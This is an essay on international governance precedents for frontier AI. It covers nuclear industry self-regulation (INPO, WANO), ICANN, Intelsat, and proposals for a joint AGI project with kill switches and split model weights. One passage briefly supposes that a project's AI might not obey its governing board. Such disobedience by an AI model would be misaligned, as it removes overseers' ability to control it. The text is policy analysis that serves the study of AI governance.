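On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but companies that had nothing to do with the accident faced new rules, delays and public hostility. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to build or run an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it since, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter by INPO. INPO now has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and some 375 staff, including about 70 on loan.

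The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to the danger the nuclear companies shared. One bad operator could ruin the others, so they had a reason to police it.

Invented figures show how strong that reason could be. Suppose one of 22 operators saves $30 million a year by neglecting maintenance, which adds one percentage point to its yearly chance of a serious accident. If an accident would cost it $1.5 billion, the neglect costs it an average of $15 million a year, which is less than it saves. But if each of the other 21 would lose $400 million through shutdowns and new rules, the neglect costs them an average of $84 million a year together. They would gain by paying for inspectors, and by punishing the careless operator if inspections did not change its behaviour.

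The law already required the companies to share part of this loss. Since 1975, every operator of a large reactor has had to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than the first layer of insurance covers. Each operator's contribution is now limited to roughly $160 million per reactor. This liability did not lead the companies to police one another before 1979, perhaps because few of them believed a serious accident would happen.

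### Grades that outsiders cannot see

INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years. The larger reviews use teams of 18 to 25 experts, some from other companies. Inspectors observe maintenance, question managers and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, and they apply standards that often go beyond federal rules. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. After a serious event anywhere in the industry, INPO can also issue recommendations that every member must follow.

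Members may not share the inspection reports with outsiders. INPO argues that plant staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, publishes its own ratings. For 2025, it placed five reactors in the second of its five categories (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

The public never sees INPO's grades, but chief executives have traditionally seen one another's at an annual conference, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose businesses he is endangering. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one chief executive, Michael Morris: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

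If a company does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership. A suspended company could lose its property insurance. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers almost all nuclear utility property in the country, according to *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (Captive International, 2024). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that NEIL insures only INPO members and that INPO's inspections influence NEIL's premiums. Federal rules require plant owners to carry property insurance, so a suspended company might be unable to run its reactors lawfully.

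NEIL also makes its members pay for one another's accidents. It can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. A company that pays $5 million a year could therefore owe up to $50 million more after a disaster at another member's plant.

Only the NRC can order a plant to close. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company, which is supposed to report it to the NRC. If the company does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

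### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's private pressure failed for several years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1984 INPO evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance", according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The following year a federal inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the company $200,000 for repeated operator errors. A later NRC document describes the operators' attitude as "generally complacent".

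On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. By the following January the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million. That month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board. Three Mile Island Alert quotes INPO as saying the plant "was an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

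INPO wanted the letter made public. On 29 January Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and the chief executive also left. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, wrote that the plant would stay closed until the Commission was satisfied that the public was safe. The NRC also imposed a fine of $1.25 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) called the largest in the agency's history. The plant reopened in 1989.

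Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the executives' removal by leaking damning information to the NRC. "Leaking" seems the wrong word, since Austin sent Pate's letter himself. The timing also suggests that INPO depended on the regulator. When INPO warned managers in 1984, they faced little more than a bad grade, and they did too little in response. When it sent its letter in 1988, the board needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. The shutdown had by then cost about 46 times as much as the record fine, so the power to close the plant was the stronger sanction. INPO still contributed a judgement from the company's own peers that its managers were to blame, which the NRC could not easily supply.

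### How well INPO works

Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and found that INPO was a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The later record is consistent with this. According to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report, the typical plant is now available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, a measure known as its capability factor. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so the government could be as responsible for the improvement as INPO. INPO's grades are confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to separate the two effects.

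One critic, Devanney, calls INPO a monopoly that the big utilities control and says it has no way to weigh the cost of its demands. A small newcomer would have reason to worry about rules that its largest competitors helped write.

Peer pressure can also work against openness. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Fear for a shared reputation gives companies a reason to hide bad news as well as to prevent accidents.

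### The same inspections without the state

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators in other countries to copy INPO. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and an international team carried out WANO's first peer review at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992, according to the association's *Our history*. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and its members share reports of accidents and near misses.

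INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include two Chinese state-owned companies. American and Chinese operators therefore accept reviews under the same criteria, despite the rivalry between their governments. The rivalry has probably still affected WANO, since INPO says complex US export controls have reduced how much it can share.

The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* explains that INPO has tighter sanctions than WANO because it works within one country's legal, regulatory and economic system. WANO's members answer to dozens of regulators, some weak and some close to the companies they oversee, and no worldwide insurer bases its cover on WANO's reviews. If an operator ignores a bad report and its own government does not mind, WANO can do little more than try to persuade the operator.

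The Tokyo Electric Power Company had belonged to WANO for more than two decades when a tsunami overwhelmed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. A stronger WANO might not have prevented the disaster, because its reviews dealt mainly with how crews ran plants and much less with flood defences. After the disaster, WANO widened its reviews and made them more frequent. It also began giving chief executives a number that ranks their performance, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. These changes brought WANO closer to INPO's methods, but it still has no regulator like the NRC to back it.

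### How ICANN governs by contract

A nuclear operator can save money by skimping on safety while others are careful. Internet names pose a different problem, because the system works only if everyone uses the same list of names.

When someone types a web address, a computer has to find the number of the machine that holds the site. The search starts from the root zone file, which lists all the top-level domains, such as .com and .de, and the servers that hold further information about each. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, coordinates this list and the supply of internet addresses.

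ICANN's authority passes down a chain of contracts. Each general-purpose domain, such as .com, has one registry, a company that keeps the master list of names in that domain. To run the domain, the registry must sign a contract with ICANN that requires it to follow ICANN's policies and deal only with registrars that ICANN has accredited. Registrars sell names to the public under their own contracts with ICANN, which require them to put some of ICANN's rules into their contracts with customers.

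In this way ICANN's rules can affect people who have never heard of it. If someone registers a company's trademark as a domain name in bad faith, the company can complain to a panel, which can order the registrar to hand over the name unless the holder quickly goes to court. ICANN can also put a registrar out of business, as it did in 2007 when it cancelled the accreditation of RegisterFly, many of whose customers were losing their names. It has much less control over country domains such as .de and .cn, because most of the bodies that run them have not signed similar contracts.

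Nobody has to use ICANN's list, and several groups have published rivals. But an internet provider that switched to a rival list while others kept ICANN's might send its customers to the wrong site or to none, so each provider does best by using the same list as the others. ICANN needs no inspectors to prevent defection because a provider that defects alone harms itself, unlike a defector in a prisoner's dilemma.

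This protection is weaker against a large group that leaves together. If ICANN used the list to punish governments, they might decide that a rival was worth the disruption, so ICANN probably keeps its authority partly by using it for few purposes. In February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused a few days later, saying that its job was to keep the internet working.

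### Why the United States gave up the contract

Until 2016 the US government held the contract under which ICANN managed the root zone. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its procedures before any change went into the root zone file. Information Today reports that NTIA called this role "limited and clerical in nature". But the government could have given the contract to someone else, so ICANN had good reason to listen to it. In 2005 ICANN was moving towards approving a .xxx domain for pornography when American officials objected. ICANN delayed the plan, rejected it in 2007, and approved the domain only in 2011.

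Other governments resented this position. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and others argued for moving control to an intergovernmental body. The United States refused, and the governments settled for an annual forum with no power to make decisions. India proposed a UN committee for internet policy in 2011. At a telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia and several other states sought a right for governments to manage internet names. The final treaty did not include this right, but the United States still rejected it. Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty.

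These bids failed mainly because a majority vote could not transfer the function. The United States held the contract, and the engineers and companies that ran the network already used ICANN's list. A UN agency would have had to persuade them to switch. Many democracies also feared that governments such as China's would use a UN body to censor the internet. ICANN gave every government at least an advisory role.

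NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would give up the contract. This was the last step in a nearly 20-year effort to privatise the system, as NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) says, but the government had postponed it for years. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made the government's special position harder to defend, and the contract gave supporters of UN control their best argument.

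NTIA made the offer on the condition that its successor not be government-led or intergovernmental, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System*. The United States thus gave up a formal power to preserve an arrangement it liked, much as Ikenberry would expect of a leading state.

Many in Congress opposed the transfer, and Congress for a time barred NTIA from spending money on it. The government could have extended the contract to September 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Instead, it accepted a plan that companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments had negotiated over two years, and let the contract expire at the end of September 2016. An ICANN affiliate now does the technical work, and representatives of the groups that use the system can reject ICANN's budget or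 remove its directors.

The United States kept some influence over ICANN, which is still a California corporation subject to American courts and sanctions law. ICANN's record since 2016 is good evidence that an established authority can operate without a state's direct supervision. But it gives little reason to think such an authority could start without a state, because the US government had paid for much of the early network and gave ICANN its function.

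### What held the firms in

| Question | INPO | WANO | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | American nuclear operators | Nuclear operators in more than 30 countries | Registries, registrars and, through them, holders of names |
| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | Inspect and grade plants, and issue some binding recommendations | Review plants and recommend changes | Apply its policies and cancel contracts |
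| Could members refuse or leave? | Yes, but they would risk their insurance | Yes, mainly at a cost to their reputation | Yes, but they would lose their place in the common system |
| Who enforced its decisions? | Other chief executives, the insurer and ultimately the NRC | Other operators, by persuasion | ICANN, through contracts that courts could uphold |
| What did the strongest state do? | The United States licensed the plants and could close them | The United States did not enforce its reviews | The United States held the key contract until 2016 and ruled out a UN successor |

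INPO relied on the threat that one member's accident posed to all the others, and on a regulator that could act when that threat was not enough. The oil industry tried to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The government suspended deepwater drilling across the industry, so one company's failure had again harmed the rest. William Reilly, who co-chaired the official inquiry, wanted a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

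But Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that the oil industry was more fragmented than the nuclear one, worried more about competition law and had trade secrets to protect. In 2011 the companies set up a safety centre within their main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, whereas INPO does not lobby. The centre also had no counterpart to NEIL, so a company could stay outside without losing its insurance.

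AI developers resemble the oil companies more than the utilities of 1979. Most of those utilities had local monopolies and little reason to hide their methods from one another. No insurer or regulator presses AI firms to keep their voluntary commitments, as both pressed utilities to meet INPO's standards. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests that governments supply part of this pressure by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to inspect the others, although the insurer could not pay for a disaster large enough to bankrupt all its owners.

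ICANN relied on control of a single point that everyone needed. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and their makers could write safety conditions into sales contracts. But a registrar that leaves ICANN's system has nothing useful to sell, while an AI developer that got chips elsewhere could train whatever it liked and might overtake the firms that kept to the conditions. Chip contracts would therefore need inspectors and a state willing to act against violators. Neither the United States nor China could count on the other to punish its own leading firm.

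## Intelsat and the proposals for a joint AI project

States can also own a technology together, which gives them less reason to police one another's firms. In 1964 the United States and its allies set up an organisation, later called Intelsat, to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. Several writers have compared it with a possible joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

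### Why the United States shared the system

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. The United States was ahead in satellites that relay telephone calls and television, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race. In May 1961 he committed the country to a global satellite system as well as a moon landing.

The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to act for the country. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any treaty existed. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds that allies had put no substantial pressure on Washington to share the system. The government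 committed itself before it worked out the arrangements.

One reason was the telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls. In 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own system, using satellites in medium orbits. Such satellites move across the sky, so AT&T would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations. The system would mainly have served the profitable route between the United States and Europe. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Poorer countries could join such a system, and the government hoped to gain influence in those countries and reduce the Soviet Union's. The American armed forces also wanted mobile ground stations.

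The United States could launch satellites without its allies, but it needed their cooperation to run a global network. Other governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies. A system imposed by the United States would also have been poor propaganda.

The United States kept the Intelsat talks away from the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand equal votes. The European governments bargained as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to offset the Europeans.

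### An American majority with limits

The agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Each member paid a set percentage of the costs and had the same percentage of the votes, according to the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Negotiators estimated each country's likely use of the system from its telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii raised the American share.

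Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Later members could take at most 17 per cent in total, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so Comsat could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61). Forethought gives an opening share of 60.1 per cent, but that would make the minimum 49.9 per cent, not the 50.5 per cent it also reports.

A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so Comsat could outvote everyone else. On 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so Comsat also needed at least 4 from Europe. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters needed to get the system running, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies could supply. But their combined share could shrink to about 7.1 as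 new members joined, and Comsat would then need one more partner.

Members took most decisions unanimously. This could mean that Comsat listened to its partners, or that they avoided fights they were bound to lose.

Members received satellite service and a return on their investment. They could also use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for the joint system. When bids were equal in quality, price and delivery, Intelsat tried to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares.

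The United States managed the system through Comsat and kept a veto over every decision. It also kept its rocket technology to itself, because the agreement's sharing rules excluded inventions related to launching. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. AI models are dual-use too, but withholding only the military part would be harder in a joint AI project.

### How the American share fell

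In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get a better deal by waiting. The United States wanted control while the members chose the type of satellite, and cared less about control afterwards. It resembled the leading state Ikenberry describes, which accepts limits on its power before its advantage fades.

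Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached all the inhabited continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Talks on permanent terms began the same year. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that members eventually built on, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

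The new agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. Each member state had one vote in an assembly, but a board with votes weighted by investment still ran the system. By July 2001 Comsat's share had fallen to 21.8 per cent, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

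The limits on rival systems also weakened. The 1964 agreement was for a "single global commercial communications satellite system", and a presidential order in 1965 restricted American launches of competing satellites. The 1973 agreement let members set up separate international systems after consulting Intelsat, whose objections would only be advisory. France and Germany still needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, and had to promise not to use the satellite commercially. Europe first launched its own Ariane rocket in 1979.

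The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but it would have had few votes, because votes depended on international calls and most of its long-distance calls were domestic. In 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, on the principle that states are equal, but Intersputnik stayed small.

By the 1980s Intelsat's main problem was competition from companies and undersea fibre-optic cables. According to GAO, President Reagan decided in 1984 that competition with Intelsat would serve the national interest. Private satellite companies complained that Intelsat paid little tax and had immunity from lawsuits, and Intelsat's own managers thought that so many governments took too long to make decisions together. After the Cold War ended, the United States also had less reason to support a system that served poorer countries.

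Intelsat decided in 1999 to become a private company. Congress passed a law in 2000 to make sure the privatisation helped competitors. According to a U.S. Senate report on the bill, the method was to deny Intelsat direct access to the American market until it privatised. Intelsat transferred its assets to a company in Bermuda on 18 July 2001. By then the United States held little more than a fifth of the shares, but it still controlled access to the market that Intelsat most wanted to enter.

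| Question | Agreement of 1964 | Agreement of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | Member states and the telephone bodies they chose to represent them | The same, in a growing number of countries (148 by 2001) |
| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | Build and run satellites, set charges and approve ground stations | The same, and advise members on their plans for separate systems |
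| Could members refuse or leave? | They could stay out, or leave on three months' notice if they paid what they owed | They could leave, or stay and build systems of their own |
| Who enforced its decisions? | Intelsat suspended members that did not pay, and the United States restricted launches of rival satellites | Intelsat, with less American help once Europe had rockets |
| What did the strongest state do? | It kept a majority of votes and supplied the manager | It accepted a minority of votes, then encouraged competitors and pressed for privatisation |

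Intelsat was a bargain with a hegemon. Countries that refused to join lost only the benefits of membership, and members gained influence over time. But members owed much of that influence to their growing ability to build their own satellites and rockets.

### A design for a joint AGI project

Forethought's report recommends Intelsat as a model because the United States might accept something similar for AI. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this idea into a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls his support tentative, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

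The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes the most advanced chips, to improve the chance that China will join later. Other countries could buy shares and become ordinary members. Very large companies could do the same, but would have no votes.

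Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits their own training to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations per model, and the project could change this limit as methods improve. A member could exceed the limit only with permission and under oversight to check that the model could not significantly automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

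The joint project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants its lead to be large enough that it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a rival catching up. If current trends continue, he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since the founders would invest in proportion to their shares, the American part of a $1 trillion run would be $520 billion. Comsat's entire share offering was $200 million, or about $2 billion in today's money.

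A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably did not exceed the training limit without permission and did not attack members, including by cyberattack. Such a country would get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut other outsiders off from all trade related to AI.

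### What 52 per cent can pass

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, but a two-thirds majority would be needed for major ones, such as which company to hire, what values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty.

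If all the equity carried votes, the United States could take any ordinary decision alone, and nobody could take one without it. For a major decision, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders have 15, so all nine founders together could just pass one. If even one founder with an average share refused, the United States would need votes from countries that were not founders. To block a major decision that the United States supported, opponents would need more than 33.3 of the remaining 48 points.

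However, the draft treaty gives companies no votes, so the American share of the votes would depend on who bought the remaining equity.

| Who holds the last 23 per cent | Points that carry votes | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold it all | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies hold it all | 77 | 67.5% | None |

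In the last case, the United States could make every major decision alone, and even amend the treaty. It could also do so before anyone had bought this equity, if unsold shares did not count. The drafters could prevent this by including shares without votes in the total, so that a two-thirds majority always required 66.7 points out of 100.

MacAskill's main text includes a better safeguard, missing from his draft treaty, which would also require at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. However many votes the United States had, it would need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision. New Zealand would count as much as the United States in this second vote, just as Delaware counted as much as Virginia in the American Senate.

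The list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run. The United States could therefore start or stop a run by itself, subject to a general safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. A partner that thought a run was dangerous would have to show that the run broke this policy or use other means to stop it.

MacAskill proposes two such means, mainly to guard against the United States seizing the project after it succeeds. Half of the computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to "kill switches" in the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and divide them among the founders if technically possible. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

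Both safeguards have gaps. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but the chips need a usable copy to run the model. A government that controlled the building might be able to extract that copy or disconnect the kill switch. If any one founder could use the switch, each would have a veto over the whole project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests avoiding this by having data centres run only while enough countries send them coded messages. If at least four of nine countries had to send messages, six would have to withhold them to shut the centres down.

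### Joint laboratories and shares in companies

Other writers would give member states a more equal role. Their usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments pay for the equipment and each member state has one vote on the governing council. Membership in a "CERN for AI" could be limited to Western allies or open to every country.

The most restrictive proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI, though companies could still build narrower systems. Its members would enforce the ban on anyone else developing such AI and share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether the ban is politically feasible. MacAskill, by contrast, gives up equality among members to make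 his project acceptable to the US government.

Governments could also leave development to companies and let the whole world buy shares in them. Bostrom (2025) proposes this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* and thinks the present situation is already fairly close to it. In his fullest version, one American company leads. Foreigners and their governments may invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country, and the US government promises not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell.

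Bostrom argues that investors with money at stake would help defend these promises. He also thinks that company law is better tested than any new treaty, and that private money would spare governments the enormous cost. He concedes that some countries would see an Intelsat-style project as more legitimate, and that its members could avoid American taxes on their profits.

Bostrom supports his claim to fairness by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. About 4.2 per cent of the world's people are American. If they owned a national AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

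However, an owner's share of the profits can be very different from their share of control. In Bostrom's example, some shares have 1,000 votes and others only one. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest, with one vote each, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widespread too. But foreign owners would have no say over the American government, which could still regulate the company or restrict its exports. After an order like the one of June 2026, they could lose access to the models while still receiving dividends.

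| Proposal | Who owns the project | Who decides | Training outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's design | Member states, companies and countries in good standing | The United States on most matters, with limits on major ones | Members stop above a set limit, and outsiders lose benefits if they exceed it |
| CERN-style project | Member states | Member states, more equally | Continues unless states agree separately to stop |
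| MAGIC | Member states | Member states together | Banned for everyone |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | The company, under its host government's laws | Continues, unless the host government suppresses competitors |

Bostrom points out that founding a joint project does not remove its rivals. In each proposal, a monopoly depends on a ban and someone to enforce it. Other writers propose inspection agencies to enforce such bans.

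### Partners of a majority owner

MacAskill does not deny that a state with 52 per cent of the votes is still a hegemon. He thinks the United States is likely to control AI with or without a joint project, and that other countries can realistically get influence over a few important decisions at most. He also expects fewer delays if the United States handles daily business.

Whether the United States would grant even this much depends on what it could do alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to bring AGI development into one government project. The government could take control of the computing power, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere in the country without formally nationalising the companies.

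The allies can exert some pressure. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory currently needs, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. Europe had nothing comparable in 1964. MacAskill admits that such threats are far from current politics, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was close. The pressure would weaken if the United States developed its own suppliers or already had enough chips.

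His ban on outside training would also remove the means Intelsat's members used to gain influence. European governments got better terms as they learned to build satellites, and eventually competed with Intelsat. The partners in an AGI project would have given up the right to develop a competing model, so for influence they would have to rely on the chip industry, their votes and the promise of a new agreement.

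MacAskill's draft sets the deadline for that agreement at five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is sooner. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the renegotiation. An AGI project might instead make the United States much stronger, and the Forethought report accepts that this would make the country less willing to give up influence later. The partners would do better to settle the essential limits before the project began.

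### China outside the project

The Soviet Union's exclusion from Intelsat did little harm because a second satellite system did not endanger the first, whereas a rival AGI project could endanger a joint one. China is also much closer to the American frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and it is far more interested in competing.

MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to allow that. Even if China bought all 23 per cent of the equity available, it could not block a major decision alone. If it stayed outside in good standing, it would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the project, because half of the 10 per cent set aside for such countries is allocated by population and the other half equally. In return, it would have to stop its own frontier training.

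The main attraction for China would be safety, since members would promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. But China would have to rely on this promise when the project was at its strongest and China had given up its own programme. The Soviet Union faced much the same sequencing problem in 1946.

Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce the risk of a race or a war, but expects a small group of allies to reach agreement faster. Bostrom thinks foreign shareholdings would make China slightly less eager to race but would not make it stop under present conditions. He allows that China might one day close its programmes for a joint intergovernmental project, but not for an American company. China would still have a reason to race under any of these arguments, though perhaps a weaker one.

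### More partners, more leaks

A joint project would give more people access to its secrets. If each of nine governments independently had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17 per cent. Bostrom thinks leaks would be especially hard to prevent in a CERN-style project with staff from all over the world. Particle physicists can publish their results, but an AGI project might have to keep its methods secret until it knew how to use them safely.

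MacAskill proposes starting with countries that already share intelligence or supply chips, and splitting the model weights among them. A thief would then need several parts to reconstruct a stored model. Splitting the weights would not protect research ideas, which an employee can remember and take to a competitor. A national project has the same weakness, as the Soviet spies in the wartime bomb programme showed, but it can restrict access without negotiating with eight other governments.

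The United States could share less with its partners, as it did with its rocket technology in Intelsat. But partners that could not examine the models would find it harder to check that the AI served the whole project and not just the United States.

### When the project becomes a government

Forethought's companion essay *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if a joint project succeeds completely. It assumes that developers can make an AI follow the goals they give it, so the project's governing board would control how its AI systems behave. If those systems could improve AI very quickly, the project might gain superintelligence long before anyone else. It could use this advantage to automate the economy, build an army or disarm other states. The board would have become a world government in practice, even if nobody had meant to create one.

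Every step could fail. Progress might be slow, competitors might catch up, the AI might not obey the board, or other countries might intervene while the project still depended on their chips. The essay claims only that a fast and concentrated advance is plausible enough to plan for. It avoids the usual objection that states would never agree to a world government, because the first signatories would think they were founding a technology project.

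The essay therefore concludes that governments should lead the project, because company boards did not develop to exercise political power. It recommends that several democracies share control, so that one leader cannot easily turn the project into a dictatorship. Their agreement should be temporary and fix each country's voting weight in advance, since a vote per person would reward a country that used AI to create vast numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and assurances of safety, because they may otherwise steal the models or attack the data centres.

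*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model to illustrate the case for involving several governments. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would have to cooperate, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The model assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but several democracies might become authoritarian together in a world crisis.

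Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a crisis, and each leader's probability of wanting an autocracy is 80 per cent in a crisis and about 13 per cent in normal times. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four want an autocracy rises to about 4 per cent, some 26 times the original figure. In a comment on the essay, Ebenezer Dukakis makes a similar objection and recommends designing global institutions to survive several failures at once, especially failures with a common cause.

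The voting rules matter as much as the number of governments. Under MacAskill's design, one government could make ordinary decisions alone, and the safeguard of needing four leaders to agree would apply only to decisions listed as major. An American president who wanted to seize the project might begin with appointments, budgets and access to the data centres.

Another reader, writing as damc4, doubts that government control would protect the public even in a democracy, because elected officials have never had the chance to gain so much power so quickly. He would divide AI training among many small computers with different owners. This would make it harder to seize power, but also harder to stop a dangerous training run, since no single board could order every owner to switch off.

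## Proposals for an agency to inspect or halt frontier AI

A joint project still needs some way to stop outsiders from training a dangerous model. Other proposals leave development to companies, or ban the most dangerous part of it, and would create an international body to monitor the companies. The proposed bodies range from one that could only call a meeting of governments to one that could close a data centre.

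### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published an appeal on frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before companies release a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

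This institution would combine consultation, common standards and perhaps inspection, the first three steps on the scale of authority. It could not order anyone to stop. The signatories also commit to very little by using the word "explore".

The trigger for intervention might come too late. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a thief could copy the model. Testing at intervals during training would give governments more warning, but developers would have to give the testers access.

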